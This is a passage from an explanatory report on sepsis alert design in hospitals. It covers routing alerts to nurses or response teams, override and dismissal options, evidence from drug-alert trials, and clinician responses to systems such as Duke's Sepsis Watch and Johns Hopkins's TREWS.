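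The nurse decides whether the physician needs to know. Physicians get only a small blue cross in the record, while the nurse gets the full message and can forward the concern by secure chat. If the nurse answers that no infection is suspected, the software mutes the alert for eight hours. The other two replies, that treatment is under way or that the nurse will notify the physician, mute it for 12 hours. A nurse who correctly sees no infection at 9 a.m. will therefore get no second alert until 5 p.m., even if the patient deteriorates at noon. The nurse can still alert the physician during that time, but has to notice the change without the software's help.

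Some evidence supports taking nurses' suspicions seriously. *Detecting sepsis*, a study of hospital patients, found that nurses suspected infection more often than physicians did, and earlier in patients who later moved to intensive care. The researchers' explanation is that bedside nurses spend much more time with patients and notice subtle changes before the vital signs change. This is a stronger argument for listening to a worried nurse than for letting a nurse who isn't worried close an alert on the physician's behalf, which San Diego's design also allows.

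False alarms placed little burden on nurses in San Diego. In earlier testing, about one in five of the model's alerts was correct, but it sent so few that a nurse would deal with only one or two false ones a month. If a less selective detector sent its alerts to nurses, responding to them could take up much of a shift.

Our Lady of the Lake Health, in Louisiana, asks for the nurse's opinion earlier. *How a Sepsis Protocol Is Changing Care Delivery for ED Nurses* (Hatfield, 2025) describes how the hospital replaced a pop-up in its emergency department with two questions about whether the patient has an altered mental state and whether the nurse, drawing on experience, suspects an infection. The software then checks other clinical data to help decide whether to start the sepsis protocol. The main aim was to reduce unnecessary testing, particularly blood cultures, which take nurses a long time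 to draw properly.

This gives nurses more influence than San Diego's design does, because their judgement helps determine whether the protocol starts. But it may suit a different kind of patient. Wardi's example of a patient COMPOSER should catch is someone whose symptoms could mean heart failure, pancreatitis, dehydration or perhaps an infection. A nurse could reasonably answer "no" when asked about infection, and a detector that relied heavily on that answer could not correct it if it was wrong.

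The hospital reports a 39% fall in sepsis mortality, but the fall can't be credited to the questions alone because the hospital also introduced IntelliSep, a rapid blood test that measures the body's response to infection. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 guideline makes no recommendation about new rapid tests of this kind because there is insufficient evidence.

Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) found in *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, an operations study with University Hospitals in Cleveland, that nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians comply with the sepsis care process. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital that reviews only its physicians' compliance could blame a physician for a delay that began when a nurse closed the alert, or credit the physician for a nurse's persistence. Adjerid, Ayvaci and Özer (2023) had argued in *Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process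 Innovation* that hospitals get the full value of an algorithm only if they redesign the work around it.

### Telephoning the physician at Duke

After its experience with the pop-up, Duke began sending sepsis alerts to nurses rather than directly to physicians. Its model, Sepsis Watch, scores every emergency patient each hour and shows each one as a coloured card on a tablet. A red card means a high risk of sepsis, and a black card means the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for it. Rapid response nurses, who normally attend patients whose condition suddenly worsens, use the tablet to monitor the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital.

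In the original workflow, the nurse reviewed the chart of each patient with a red or black card and telephoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a "treatment" page and tracked the bundle until it was complete. If not, the nurse moved the card to a "screened" page. Duke's clinicians had asked for the tracking because they believed most failures came from poor follow-up and relatively few from missed diagnoses.

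The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis and could not move a card without talking to a physician. Physicians could still decline, but only by talking to a colleague, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking a box.

*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. If each patient took ten minutes of nursing time, an illustrative figure, the total would be three and a half hours a day. The threshold for a red card had a positive predictive value of 20%, so about four in five red cards would be false alarms. Nurses had to call physicians about every red card, so physicians avoided the repeated pop-ups but still received the false alarms.

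Duke's developers invited the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish to study what happened. The project's research included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. For a separate study, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight response nurses, starting four months after launch.

Physicians told Sandhu that they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up, but they also resented the interruptions. "Every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow," one said. Another noticed that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a Sepsis Watch nurse would call about an hour later about an infection he had already considered, a weakness similar to one in Epic's first model. The calls went to the attending physician, who then had to find the resident and the bedside nurse to pass on the message.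 If the physician was resuscitating someone, the nurse calling might wait an hour or two to get through, which is a large part of SEP-1's three-hour window if the clock has already started.

The nurses had to call physicians they didn't know with advice they couldn't explain. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nursing team, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when physicians asked why the software had flagged someone, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." To get physicians to listen, the nurses read the chart first and opened with a detail from it, to show that they weren't making a cold call. They also grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good moment.

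Nobody had designed these practices. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call them repair work, meaning the labour of mending working relationships that a new system has disrupted, and argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it. A hospital that overlooks this work may budget for someone to watch a screen when the job is mostly persuasion, and so hire the wrong person or allow too little time.

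One nurse told Sandhu that she didn't argue with physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, because they could see the patient and she was looking at a computer. Deferring for that reason was sensible, but it made the call more a reminder than a second opinion. Even so, some physicians who distrusted a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner because of it.

Some nurses waited for more results before calling physicians about high-risk patients, which used up part of the warning time the model was meant to provide. Duke later stopped requiring calls when physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. This spared physicians some useless interruptions and let nurses close some alerts after checking only the chart.

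These interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Sandhu interviewed 15 people at one academic hospital about the program's first months, and four of them had helped to develop it.

*TJU DART Phase II Pilot* (2023) describes how Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals in Philadelphia combined automated detection with nurse navigators and remote sepsis consultations. A consultant could help when a remote nurse and a treating physician disagree. Elven Mitchell says a central team at his Kaiser hospital has not relieved bedside staff of false alarms, because they must still check every alert.

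At Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC), by contrast, inpatient staff see an alert that fired in the emergency department in a sidebar for 12 hours, but a critical care outreach team is responsible for completing the bundle. VUMC's *Sepsis notification for VUH clinical staff to be displayed in sidebar* (2024) tells inpatient staff that the alert "is for visibility only." This protects ward nurses from extra tasks, but it could also make them slower to object, since the decision appears to be somebody else's.

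### Calling a response team automatically

Hospitals can also have the software notify a response team without waiting for a nurse or physician to ask for help. The largest recent study of this approach, by Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026), covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The study used the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of serious decline from any cause, so its results are only indirect evidence about sepsis alerts.

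The index recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. RWJBarnabas chose to notify the rapid response team instead of the attending physician or bedside nurse, and defined the highest-risk category as a score of 60 or more, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. After the change, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of their hospital stays that included a response team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

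After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted figures imply a 24% reduction, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods, and adjustment may not have removed the full effect of those differences. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts in the record, and the researchers think these worked together with the automatic notifications. The extra team visits are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because that would require about one life saved for every four extra visits.

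The team evidently still had discretion. More than 60% of high-risk stays had no activation even after notifications became automatic, presumably because someone reviewed the case and decided against it. Transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly. That could mean the team treated patients early enough to keep them on the ward, or that many of the extra visits were unnecessary.

The number of activations can't show which it was. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al.) used the same index and found fewer escalations, but it counted a response team activation as a bad outcome, along with intensive care transfer and cardiac arrest, whereas the New Jersey plan included more activations.

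Who is on the team matters as much as how fast it arrives. MI-HMS, a Michigan hospital quality program, cites a study in which a sepsis team of physician assistants and nurse practitioners raised adherence to sepsis evaluation and order set use from 48% to 86%. Those figures measure whether staff followed the process, not whether more patients survived. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners can also write SEP-1's fluid exception, so they could settle a dispute like Adam Hart's immediately.

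### Code sepsis

The 2026 guideline recommends a "code sepsis", also called a "sepsis huddle", which brings staff from several disciplines to the bedside after a positive screen. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, so a hospital with too few staff at night could reasonably decide against it.

A mandatory code sepsis can require staff to come and assess the patient without requiring any treatment. They may conclude that the patient has heart failure, or has sepsis but should get less fluid. In Nevada, a physician settled the argument over the dialysis patient because he happened to overhear it. Before anyone started the fluids, a huddle would have brought together the nurse who had seen the catheter and a physician who could change the order. Duke's nurses also thought it would be easier to talk to physicians in person, although a nurse may still not speak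 up in front of a senior doctor.

Bedside assessments can change care even when the patient turns out not to be in danger. Elaine Chen summarises a survey at an academic medical centre that followed 247 alerts from an early warning system. Clinicians considered about 80% of the patients stable both before and after the alert, yet they changed the management of about half, mostly by monitoring them more closely and ordering basic tests. Fewer than half of the surveys came back, so the true figures could be rather different.

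Alerting a team takes more staff time than alerting one nurse. At Michigan's threshold, Epic's first model would produce about 158 false alarms per 1,000 admissions. If four people spent ten minutes on each, that would take 105 staff hours, compared with 26 for one nurse working alone. At the higher threshold tested at Mass General Brigham, the second version would produce about 68 false alarms per 1,000 admissions, which would take a four-person team 45 staff hours.

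A hospital could save much of the time its staff spend responding to alerts by sending one nurse first and calling the rest of the team only if the nurse can't rule out sepsis. But the nurse could then end the response alone, and a patient whose sepsis the nurse missed would never get the team huddle.

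## Designing the override

Anyone who receives a sepsis alert needs a way to decline it, and the hospital decides how much effort declining takes. The options in the table below are ordered from least to most compulsory. The times are rough assumptions, because they depend on the software and on how busy the ward is.

| Design | What declining takes | Time per alert | Likely effect on compliance |
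|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | A glance | Small, because staff can easily miss it |
| Dismissible pop-up | One click | 5 seconds | Modest, and weaker if most alerts are false |
| Dismissal with a reason | Choosing or typing a reason | 15–30 seconds | Somewhat larger on average, but inconsistent |
| Preselected orders | Unticking the unwanted ones | Up to a minute to check the list | Larger, because accepting everything is easiest |
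| Standing order | Cancelling it before a nurse carries it out | None for a physician who agrees, a minute or more for one who doesn't | High, including for patients who shouldn't get the treatment |
| Hard stop | Persuading a second person to approve | Several minutes for two people | Probably the highest, with a risk of delaying other care |

Even a short override step takes up substantial staff time when alerts are frequent. At Michigan's threshold, Epic's first model would produce about 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions, so giving a reason, at 20 seconds each, would take about an hour of staff time. If physicians had to talk to a colleague for five minutes to reject each of the 158 false alarms, the conversations would take 26 staff hours, counting both people's time.

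Preselected orders and standing orders can look alike on a screen, but preselected orders wait for a physician's signature, while standing orders go ahead without one. If the physician is busy resuscitating someone else, the patient gets full treatment under standing orders but none under preselected ones. Preselection can still influence what a physician who is present orders. When North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions, some health systems pre-filled the order form with three, five or seven days' supply, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*.

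### Experiments with drug alerts

Most of the experimental evidence on forcing clinicians to follow alerts comes from drug orders. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a near-hard stop or to standard practice. The alert concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. If a clinician ordered one for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* that the clinician could get past the block by certifying that the patient had a type of pneumonia the antibiotic treats, or by contacting the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist called the prescriber and recommended stopping the combination.

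Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts in the near-hard-stop group and 14% in the control group. But four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but the university's review board stopped the trial after six months. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

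The block fired 194 times and led clinicians to give up about 85 more orders than the control group's rate would predict. Four patients had treatment delayed, or about one for every 21 extra orders avoided. The main measure was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes, so it probably counted those four patients as successes, and a hospital that tracked only compliance would have thought the alert was working very well.

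Drug alerts can also cause harm by changing practice too much. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found mostly benefits. But it also mentions a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert prompted staff to give heart surgery patients shorter courses of preventive antibiotics.

Another trial from the same group, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested a milder form of compulsion on orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of alerts that required a response and 28% of passive ones, so requiring an extra click doesn't necessarily make them reconsider.

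Reviews that combine many trials give more support for requiring a reason for each override. Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 randomised trials of decision support and found that systems with this requirement had about 11 times the odds of success. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 64, so the effect's size is very uncertain, and success could mean a better process without healthier patients. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) gives a more useful estimate. Across 122 trials, decision support increased the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Systems that required a reason did 4.8 points better than those that didn't, and systems that let clinicians place the order from within the alert did 4.4 points better. Neither comparison adjusted for other differences between the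 systems. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 points.

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale review of 32 articles on hard stops. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of the four compared how often the two designs harmed patients. To get around hard stops, some clinicians at one hospital avoided a chemotherapy note template that contained them, and some at another appeared to be entering false data to keep an alert from firing.

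### How far the drug results apply to sepsis

The drug trials are good evidence that clinicians respond to strong compulsion and that it can delay necessary care, but much weaker evidence that a hard stop would improve sepsis treatment. A patient's record shows whether they are taking both warfarin and a particular antibiotic, but it can't establish whether they have sepsis. A physician who rejects a sepsis alert is therefore more likely to be right than one who rejects a warning about a well-established drug interaction.

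Strom's software also had a specific dangerous order to block, whereas a sepsis alert usually concerns treatment that nobody has ordered yet. A hard stop for sepsis would therefore have to block something else, such as the patient's chart or the next unrelated order. That could delay a painkiller or a scan, and perhaps the information the physician needs to judge whether the alert is right. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports interviews in which users of Epic's sepsis alert already complained that they had to leave the alert window to review the patient's chart.

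Discharge is an exception because there is a specific order to block. Gary Tamkin, an executive at a physician staffing company, recommends a hard stop when an emergency department is about to send home a patient with a fast pulse, as Kusterbeck (2024) reports in *ED Malpractice Claims Alleging Missed Sepsis Include These Allegations*. The physician has to re-evaluate the patient, then either change the plan or document why discharge is still appropriate. A false alarm takes a few minutes and doesn't expose anyone to unnecessary treatment.

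Sepsis alerts also differ from drug warnings in what compliance requires. A clinician complies with a drug warning by not placing an order, but several people have to act before a patient gets a sepsis bundle. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a trial of reminder pages about unfinished bundles, paging increased the share of patients with complete orders by 8.5 percentage points, from 21.1% to 29.6%, but the share who received all the care on time rose by only 5.6 points. A third of the improvement was lost after the orders were placed, when a stricter pop-up for the physician would have had little effect.

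### Asking for a reason

The best-known trial of requiring written reasons concerned antibiotics. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians in 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. In some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification. They could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription.

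Unwarranted prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices that used these justifications, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment for existing trends, the justifications accounted for about 7 percentage points of the fall. An earlier pilot by the same research program, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect on the same kind of prescribing, which fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole study. The pilot was smaller than the main trial, but it shows how much prescribing can change when clinicians know that researchers are watching.

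Clinicians in Meeker's trial had to justify giving antibiotics, whereas sepsis alerts usually require them to justify withholding treatment. If clinicians again tend to avoid the choice they have to justify, they will give more antibiotics, including to patients who don't have sepsis. A hospital could reduce that bias by requiring a short reason for either choice, or by asking physicians who start antibiotics after an alert to justify continuing them two days later.

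The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are often uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined millions of overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and, for another 43%, chose "physician approved override", which shows who made the decision but not why. They typed a reason for fewer than one in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

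A plausible reason may be inaccurate too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked the records for a sample of overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. In 121 cases the override was appropriate and the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed monitoring in only 43. Promises like these are common. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians gave a reason for 742 overrides, and in 650 of them it was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

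A plan to reassess can be a good response to a sepsis alert, as long as someone carries it out. The software should therefore record the plan as a task with a deadline and an owner. If the physician chooses "will repeat lactate", the form can order the test at the same time.

### Choosing the replies

Clinicians need a few replies to the alert that match their conclusions. "Not sepsis" is too broad, because it could mean the patient has no infection or has an infection but no organ damage yet. In the second case, the patient may need antibiotics and closer monitoring. "Override" is worse, because it could also mean the physician accepts the diagnosis but wants to change one treatment.

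Physicians should be able to postpone a sepsis alert without ruling out sepsis. A physician who can't leave a dying patient has made no judgement about the person flagged for sepsis. If the only way to close the alert is to choose "not sepsis", the record will wrongly show that the physician ruled it out. The protocol for the SCREEN trial, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), let physicians say whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis, ask for a reminder later, or say that they were not on the patient's primary team. After either of the last two replies, the alert reappeared whenever that physician reopened the file. This leaves the question of sepsis open, but it doesn't help the patient if the physician doesn't return to the file.

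Ochsner Health in Louisiana gave physicians four ways to opt out of its inpatient alert, as Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alert to Action*. They could say that the patient didn't have sepsis, was already receiving adequate treatment or was on comfort measures, or that they were only reviewing the chart. Nurses answered three questions, about infection, other warning signs and organ dysfunction. Nurses who answered yes to all three could order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer visible to the whole team.

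Staff answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients and started the protocol for 39 of them, or 16%. Fixler and colleagues consider this better than the 8–12% of all the system's alerts that led to action. The comparison is generous, because these 237 patients had already passed a screen that most of the 1,959 screened patients did not. Staff reported that 182 of the 237 were already receiving appropriate care, so the low figure isn't evidence of neglect. For those patients, the alert probably came too late to be of much use.

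Typed explanations should be optional for common replies and required only for "other", because most people can't write a useful sentence dozens of times a day. The written justifications in Meeker's trial may have worked partly because clinicians knew colleagues would see them. A sepsis form can get some of the same effect by showing the physician's reply to the bedside nurse, who may know something that contradicts it.

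### How long a dismissal lasts

A dismissal has to silence the alert for a while, or the same message will keep returning. These are the periods that the designers of three sepsis alerts chose:

| System | Reply or circumstance | How long the alert stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, Arabi and colleagues | Consistent with sepsis | 24 hours |
| | Not consistent with sepsis | 12 hours |
| Ochsner physicians, Fixler and colleagues | Not sepsis, or already treated | 24 hours |
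| | Comfort measures | The rest of the stay |
| | Reviewing the chart | 24 hours, for that clinician only |
| Riyadh emergency department | Sepsis suspected | 48 hours |
| | Sepsis not suspected | 24 hours |
| | Resuscitation status rules out intensive care for sepsis | Indefinitely |

The Riyadh figures come from Alsolamy, Al Salamah and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*. All of these periods are long for an illness that can develop in a few hours. In SCREEN and Riyadh, the longest ordinary pause in alerts followed a reply that the patient might well have sepsis. That pause makes sense only if treatment starts. If the physician agrees with the alert and is then called away, the software should detect that nobody has given antibiotics.

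Permanently silencing the alert is also risky. In SCREEN, a do-not-resuscitate order switched the alert off. Such an order means staff should not attempt to restart the patient's heart, but the patient may still want antibiotics for pneumonia. Ochsner's comfort measures category is a better reason to switch it off, because those patients have usually decided against treatment aimed at recovery.

New information should end a dismissal early. A hospital might reopen the alert if systolic blood pressure falls below 90, lactate rises above 2 mmol/L, the patient begins to need oxygen, or bacteria grow in a blood culture. A score that stays above the threshold is not new information. The hospital can also silence the alert for one clinician only. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested alerts about kidney injury that each clinician saw at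 most once every 24 hours for as long as the problem lasted, so a colleague who took over at the evening shift change would still see the alert.

The following set of replies combines these choices. The periods are only a starting point, and a hospital should check them against its own records to see how many patients cleared by clinicians later developed sepsis, and how soon.

| Reply | What happens next | When the alert returns |
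|---|---|---|
| Examined; no infection suspected | The bedside nurse sees the reply | After 6 hours, or on new information |
| Infection likely; no new organ dysfunction | The form offers antibiotics and hourly vital signs | After 3 hours, or on new information |
| Already treating sepsis | The software checks which steps are complete | When a step is nearly overdue |
| Sepsis likely; change a step | The physician edits each treatment separately | When a remaining step is nearly overdue |
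| Cannot assess now | The alert goes to a named colleague as well | After 15 minutes |
| Not my patient | The alert goes to the responsible clinician | At once, for that clinician |
| Comfort care only | The team confirms the patient's wishes | If those wishes change |

### When nobody answers

Clinicians often leave alerts unacknowledged, even when a hospital works hard to prevent it. Critical Care Reviews reports that in SCREEN, physicians acknowledged the alert for 72% of flagged patients and nurses for 73%, although the hospitals had trained their staff, sent a notification to the charge nurse's mobile device and given managers reports every two weeks. Physicians saw the message only when they opened the patient's file, so some probably never knew about it.

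If a physician doesn't respond to an alert, the software should send it to someone else. Treating silence as refusal could deprive a patient of the alert's benefit because the physician's phone had no battery, while treating it as consent would start treatment that nobody had judged necessary. For example, a hospital could page the physician at once, notify the charge nurse after 10 minutes and send a response team after 20. If the patient's blood pressure is already low, the team should go immediately. Each additional page is another interruption, so the hospital should reserve this sequence for alerts accurate enough to justify a bedside visit.

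### Requiring an assessment and leaving treatment open

A duty to assess a patient is much easier to defend than a duty to treat, because a nurse or physician can stop an examination as soon as another explanation for the alert becomes clear, while two litres of fluid are hard to remove once given. The assessment also gives the physician the information needed to choose a treatment.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) requires an examination after every alert, and a team huddle when the system recommends one, but doesn't fix the treatment in advance. According to CHOP's *Sepsis — Best Practice Alert*, a nurse who receives the alert must check the child's neurological state and capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it. For a huddle, the nurse pushes a wall button to call the critical care team. The team must include at least a critical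 care fellow or nurse practitioner, the charge nurse and the bedside nurse, who decide on a plan together.

SCREEN also separated the two duties. Arabi and colleagues explain that physicians were asked to assess the patient but made their own treatment decisions. A hospital using this approach should specify who must examine the patient, how soon, and what they must record. For most alerts, that might mean an examination within 30 minutes by someone who can order treatment, a fresh set of vital signs, and one of the replies in the table above. Once the clinician has done that, they need no further approval to decline the bundle.

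A clinician can still click "examined" without going to the bedside. Requiring a new measurement makes this harder, though not impossible. Accepting some false entries is better than locking the patient's chart until the form is complete, because the patient would suffer for the clinician's shortcut. An assessment rule also does little good if nobody is free to carry it out, so a hospital in that position needs a higher alert threshold or more staff.

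Tests fall between assessment and treatment. A standing order for a lactate test is usually reasonable, since the risk to the patient is small and the result can help determine whether the patient has sepsis. But the test takes a nurse's time, and a lactate level raised by something other than sepsis may start the SEP-1 time limits.

### A patient with leukaemia and a patient with kidney failure

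Suppose a man with leukaemia comes to the emergency department ten days after chemotherapy. His temperature is 38.6°C, his pulse is 112 and his systolic blood pressure is a normal 118. Chemotherapy has left him with a very low white blood cell count and few platelets. A rule like the one in Riyadh would count the temperature, the pulse and the low white cell count as signs of inflammation, and SEP-1 lists a low platelet count as a sign of organ dysfunction.

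The physician may correctly conclude that chemotherapy explains both blood counts and that the man doesn't have sepsis. But the man still needs antibiotics quickly, because he has too few white cells to fight an infection. The American oncology and infectious-disease societies recommend a first dose within an hour of triage for patients like him. A form that offers only "sepsis" or "not sepsis" would let the physician give the right diagnosis and close the alert without being prompted to order antibiotics.

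Ochsner's nursing questions were designed for inpatients, but they show how this could happen. The third question is whether the patient has organ dysfunction that isn't due to a chronic condition. If the platelets were the only abnormality, a nurse could correctly answer no because of the leukaemia, and the software would silence the nurse's alert for 24 hours. With the replies suggested above, the physician would choose "infection likely; no new organ dysfunction", and the form would open the orders for fever with a low white cell count, without requiring a large volume of fluid. A nurse would check his vital signs every hour, and a fall in blood pressure would reopen the alert at once.

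The second patient weighs 70 kilograms, receives dialysis through a catheter in her chest, and has a temperature of 38.4°C and a blood pressure of 82/50. Her creatinine has been high for years, so the alert shouldn't count it as new organ damage. Her low blood pressure is enough reason for concern, and the catheter could be the source of an infection. The physician agrees that she probably has septic shock and wants blood cultures and antibiotics immediately, but only 500 millilitres of fluid at first.

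If her physician must accept or decline the bundle as a whole, accepting it means ordering 2.1 litres of fluid, and declining it could delay the antibiotics. The form should list each step separately and leave the fluid volume blank for patients on dialysis, so that the physician has to choose one. If the physician chooses a smaller volume, the form can record it and the reason in the wording that SEP-1 requires. After she has received the 500 millilitres, the form should prompt someone to examine her again before she gets more fluid or a drug to raise her blood pressure.

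Nurses need an override too. They usually can't prescribe a smaller volume of fluid, but the hospital can let them pause the fluid and continue the antibiotics while they call a physician. Such a rule would have given Adam Hart an official way to object in Nevada, without requiring the charge nurse to give up on urgent treatment.

### The case for default treatment in shock

A serious argument against leaving the treatment decision open when a patient is in shock is that some of these patients die within hours, and waiting for an assessment can delay treatment. If one physician covers several wards at night, a nurse may have to watch a patient's blood pressure fall while trying to reach someone who can order antibiotics. Prescott and colleagues recommend antibiotics within an hour for shock even when sepsis is only possible, so the physician will usually order them anyway.

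Arabi and colleagues cite an observational study of 5,072 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock that linked higher mortality to delays of 125 minutes for antibiotics, 100 minutes for fluids and only 20 minutes for measuring lactate. A lactate test doesn't treat anyone, so the delays were probably also a sign of confusing cases or overstretched staff. The study is a reason to treat patients quickly, but it can't establish how many lives a standing order would save.

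The argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, however. Suppose a hospital would accept five needless first doses of antibiotics to treat one patient in septic shock sooner. By the formula used earlier for setting thresholds, the default is worthwhile if more than about 17% of the patients who receive it have sepsis. The share is probably well above that among patients with low blood pressure and a suspected infection, but it may not be among patients who merely have a high score from the software.

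A standing order for shock should start with what a nurse finds at the bedside. If a repeat measurement confirms low blood pressure and the nurse suspects an infection, the nurse could draw blood cultures, check for allergies and give the first dose of antibiotics while a colleague calls the physician. The physician could cancel the order at any point. Someone with authority to change the treatment would still have to see the patient, because internal bleeding and heart failure can also cause low blood pressure, and antibiotics treat neither.

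The argument for starting treatment by default, before a physician arrives, is weaker for a full 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram. That volume could seriously harm a patient whose shock comes from a failing heart, and the guideline recommends it only conditionally. A hospital could authorise a smaller initial volume, exclude patients with known heart or kidney failure, and require an examination before anyone gives more. The benefit will depend on staffing. The default would make little difference in an emergency department where a physician can reach any bed within five minutes, but it could save a patient on a distant ward an hour's wait at night.

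## Why physicians follow or dismiss recommendations

Clinicians leave many alerts unanswered. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that users of most decision-support systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to them. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

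A rate that low may be reasonable. In the Michigan validation of Epic's first model, 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so a clinician who always judged correctly would have dismissed 88% of the alerts. But the rate doesn't show whether staff acted on the right alerts. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 alerts, 120 of them correct, and staff act on 130. Those 130 could include nearly all of the correct alerts if staff look at every patient and judge well, but only about 16 if they answer whichever alerts arrive when they aren't busy.

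To find out whether an override was right, someone has to read the chart. Slight and colleagues reviewed the charts for 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care and judged about 68% of the overrides appropriate. They sampled the clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may not hold for others. A similar review of sepsis overrides would be less reliable because physicians often disagree about the diagnosis.

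Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after many false or unhelpful alerts. It differs from sensible scepticism because a fatigued clinician also misses correct alerts. An emergency physician interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) said she already had more than 20 interruptions an hour and that further inaccurate ones became "noise in the background."

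Field data fit this account. Duke's staff cancelled most notifications from their constant pop-up, while San Diego's nurses, who got very few alerts, rarely closed one without replying. But the two alerts also differed in accuracy and in who received them, so the comparison can't show how much the number of alerts affected staff responses.

### Two sepsis alerts with opposite receptions

Clinicians respond to alerts from TREWS, Johns Hopkins's sepsis warning system, at an unusually high rate. Over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 patient encounters and sent 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 53% within an hour. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, which means they confirmed roughly 10,700 alerts, evaluated but did not confirm 17,400,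 and never evaluated 3,500.

Clinicians may also have accepted too many alerts. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that researchers reviewing the records found 9,805 cases of sepsis, of which TREWS had flagged 82%, or about 8,040. If each alert concerned a different patient, clinicians confirmed sepsis in at least 2,600 patients who didn't meet the researchers' definition. The definition may have missed patients whose sepsis was clear at the bedside, or the alert may have persuaded some physicians to diagnose sepsis in people who didn't have it. These totals can't show which explanation is right.

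Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the sites, a 285-bed community hospital, in 2018 and 2019 to learn why clinicians used the system. Everyone interviewed preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, which fired when a patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted clinicians to order another lactate test every time someone opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

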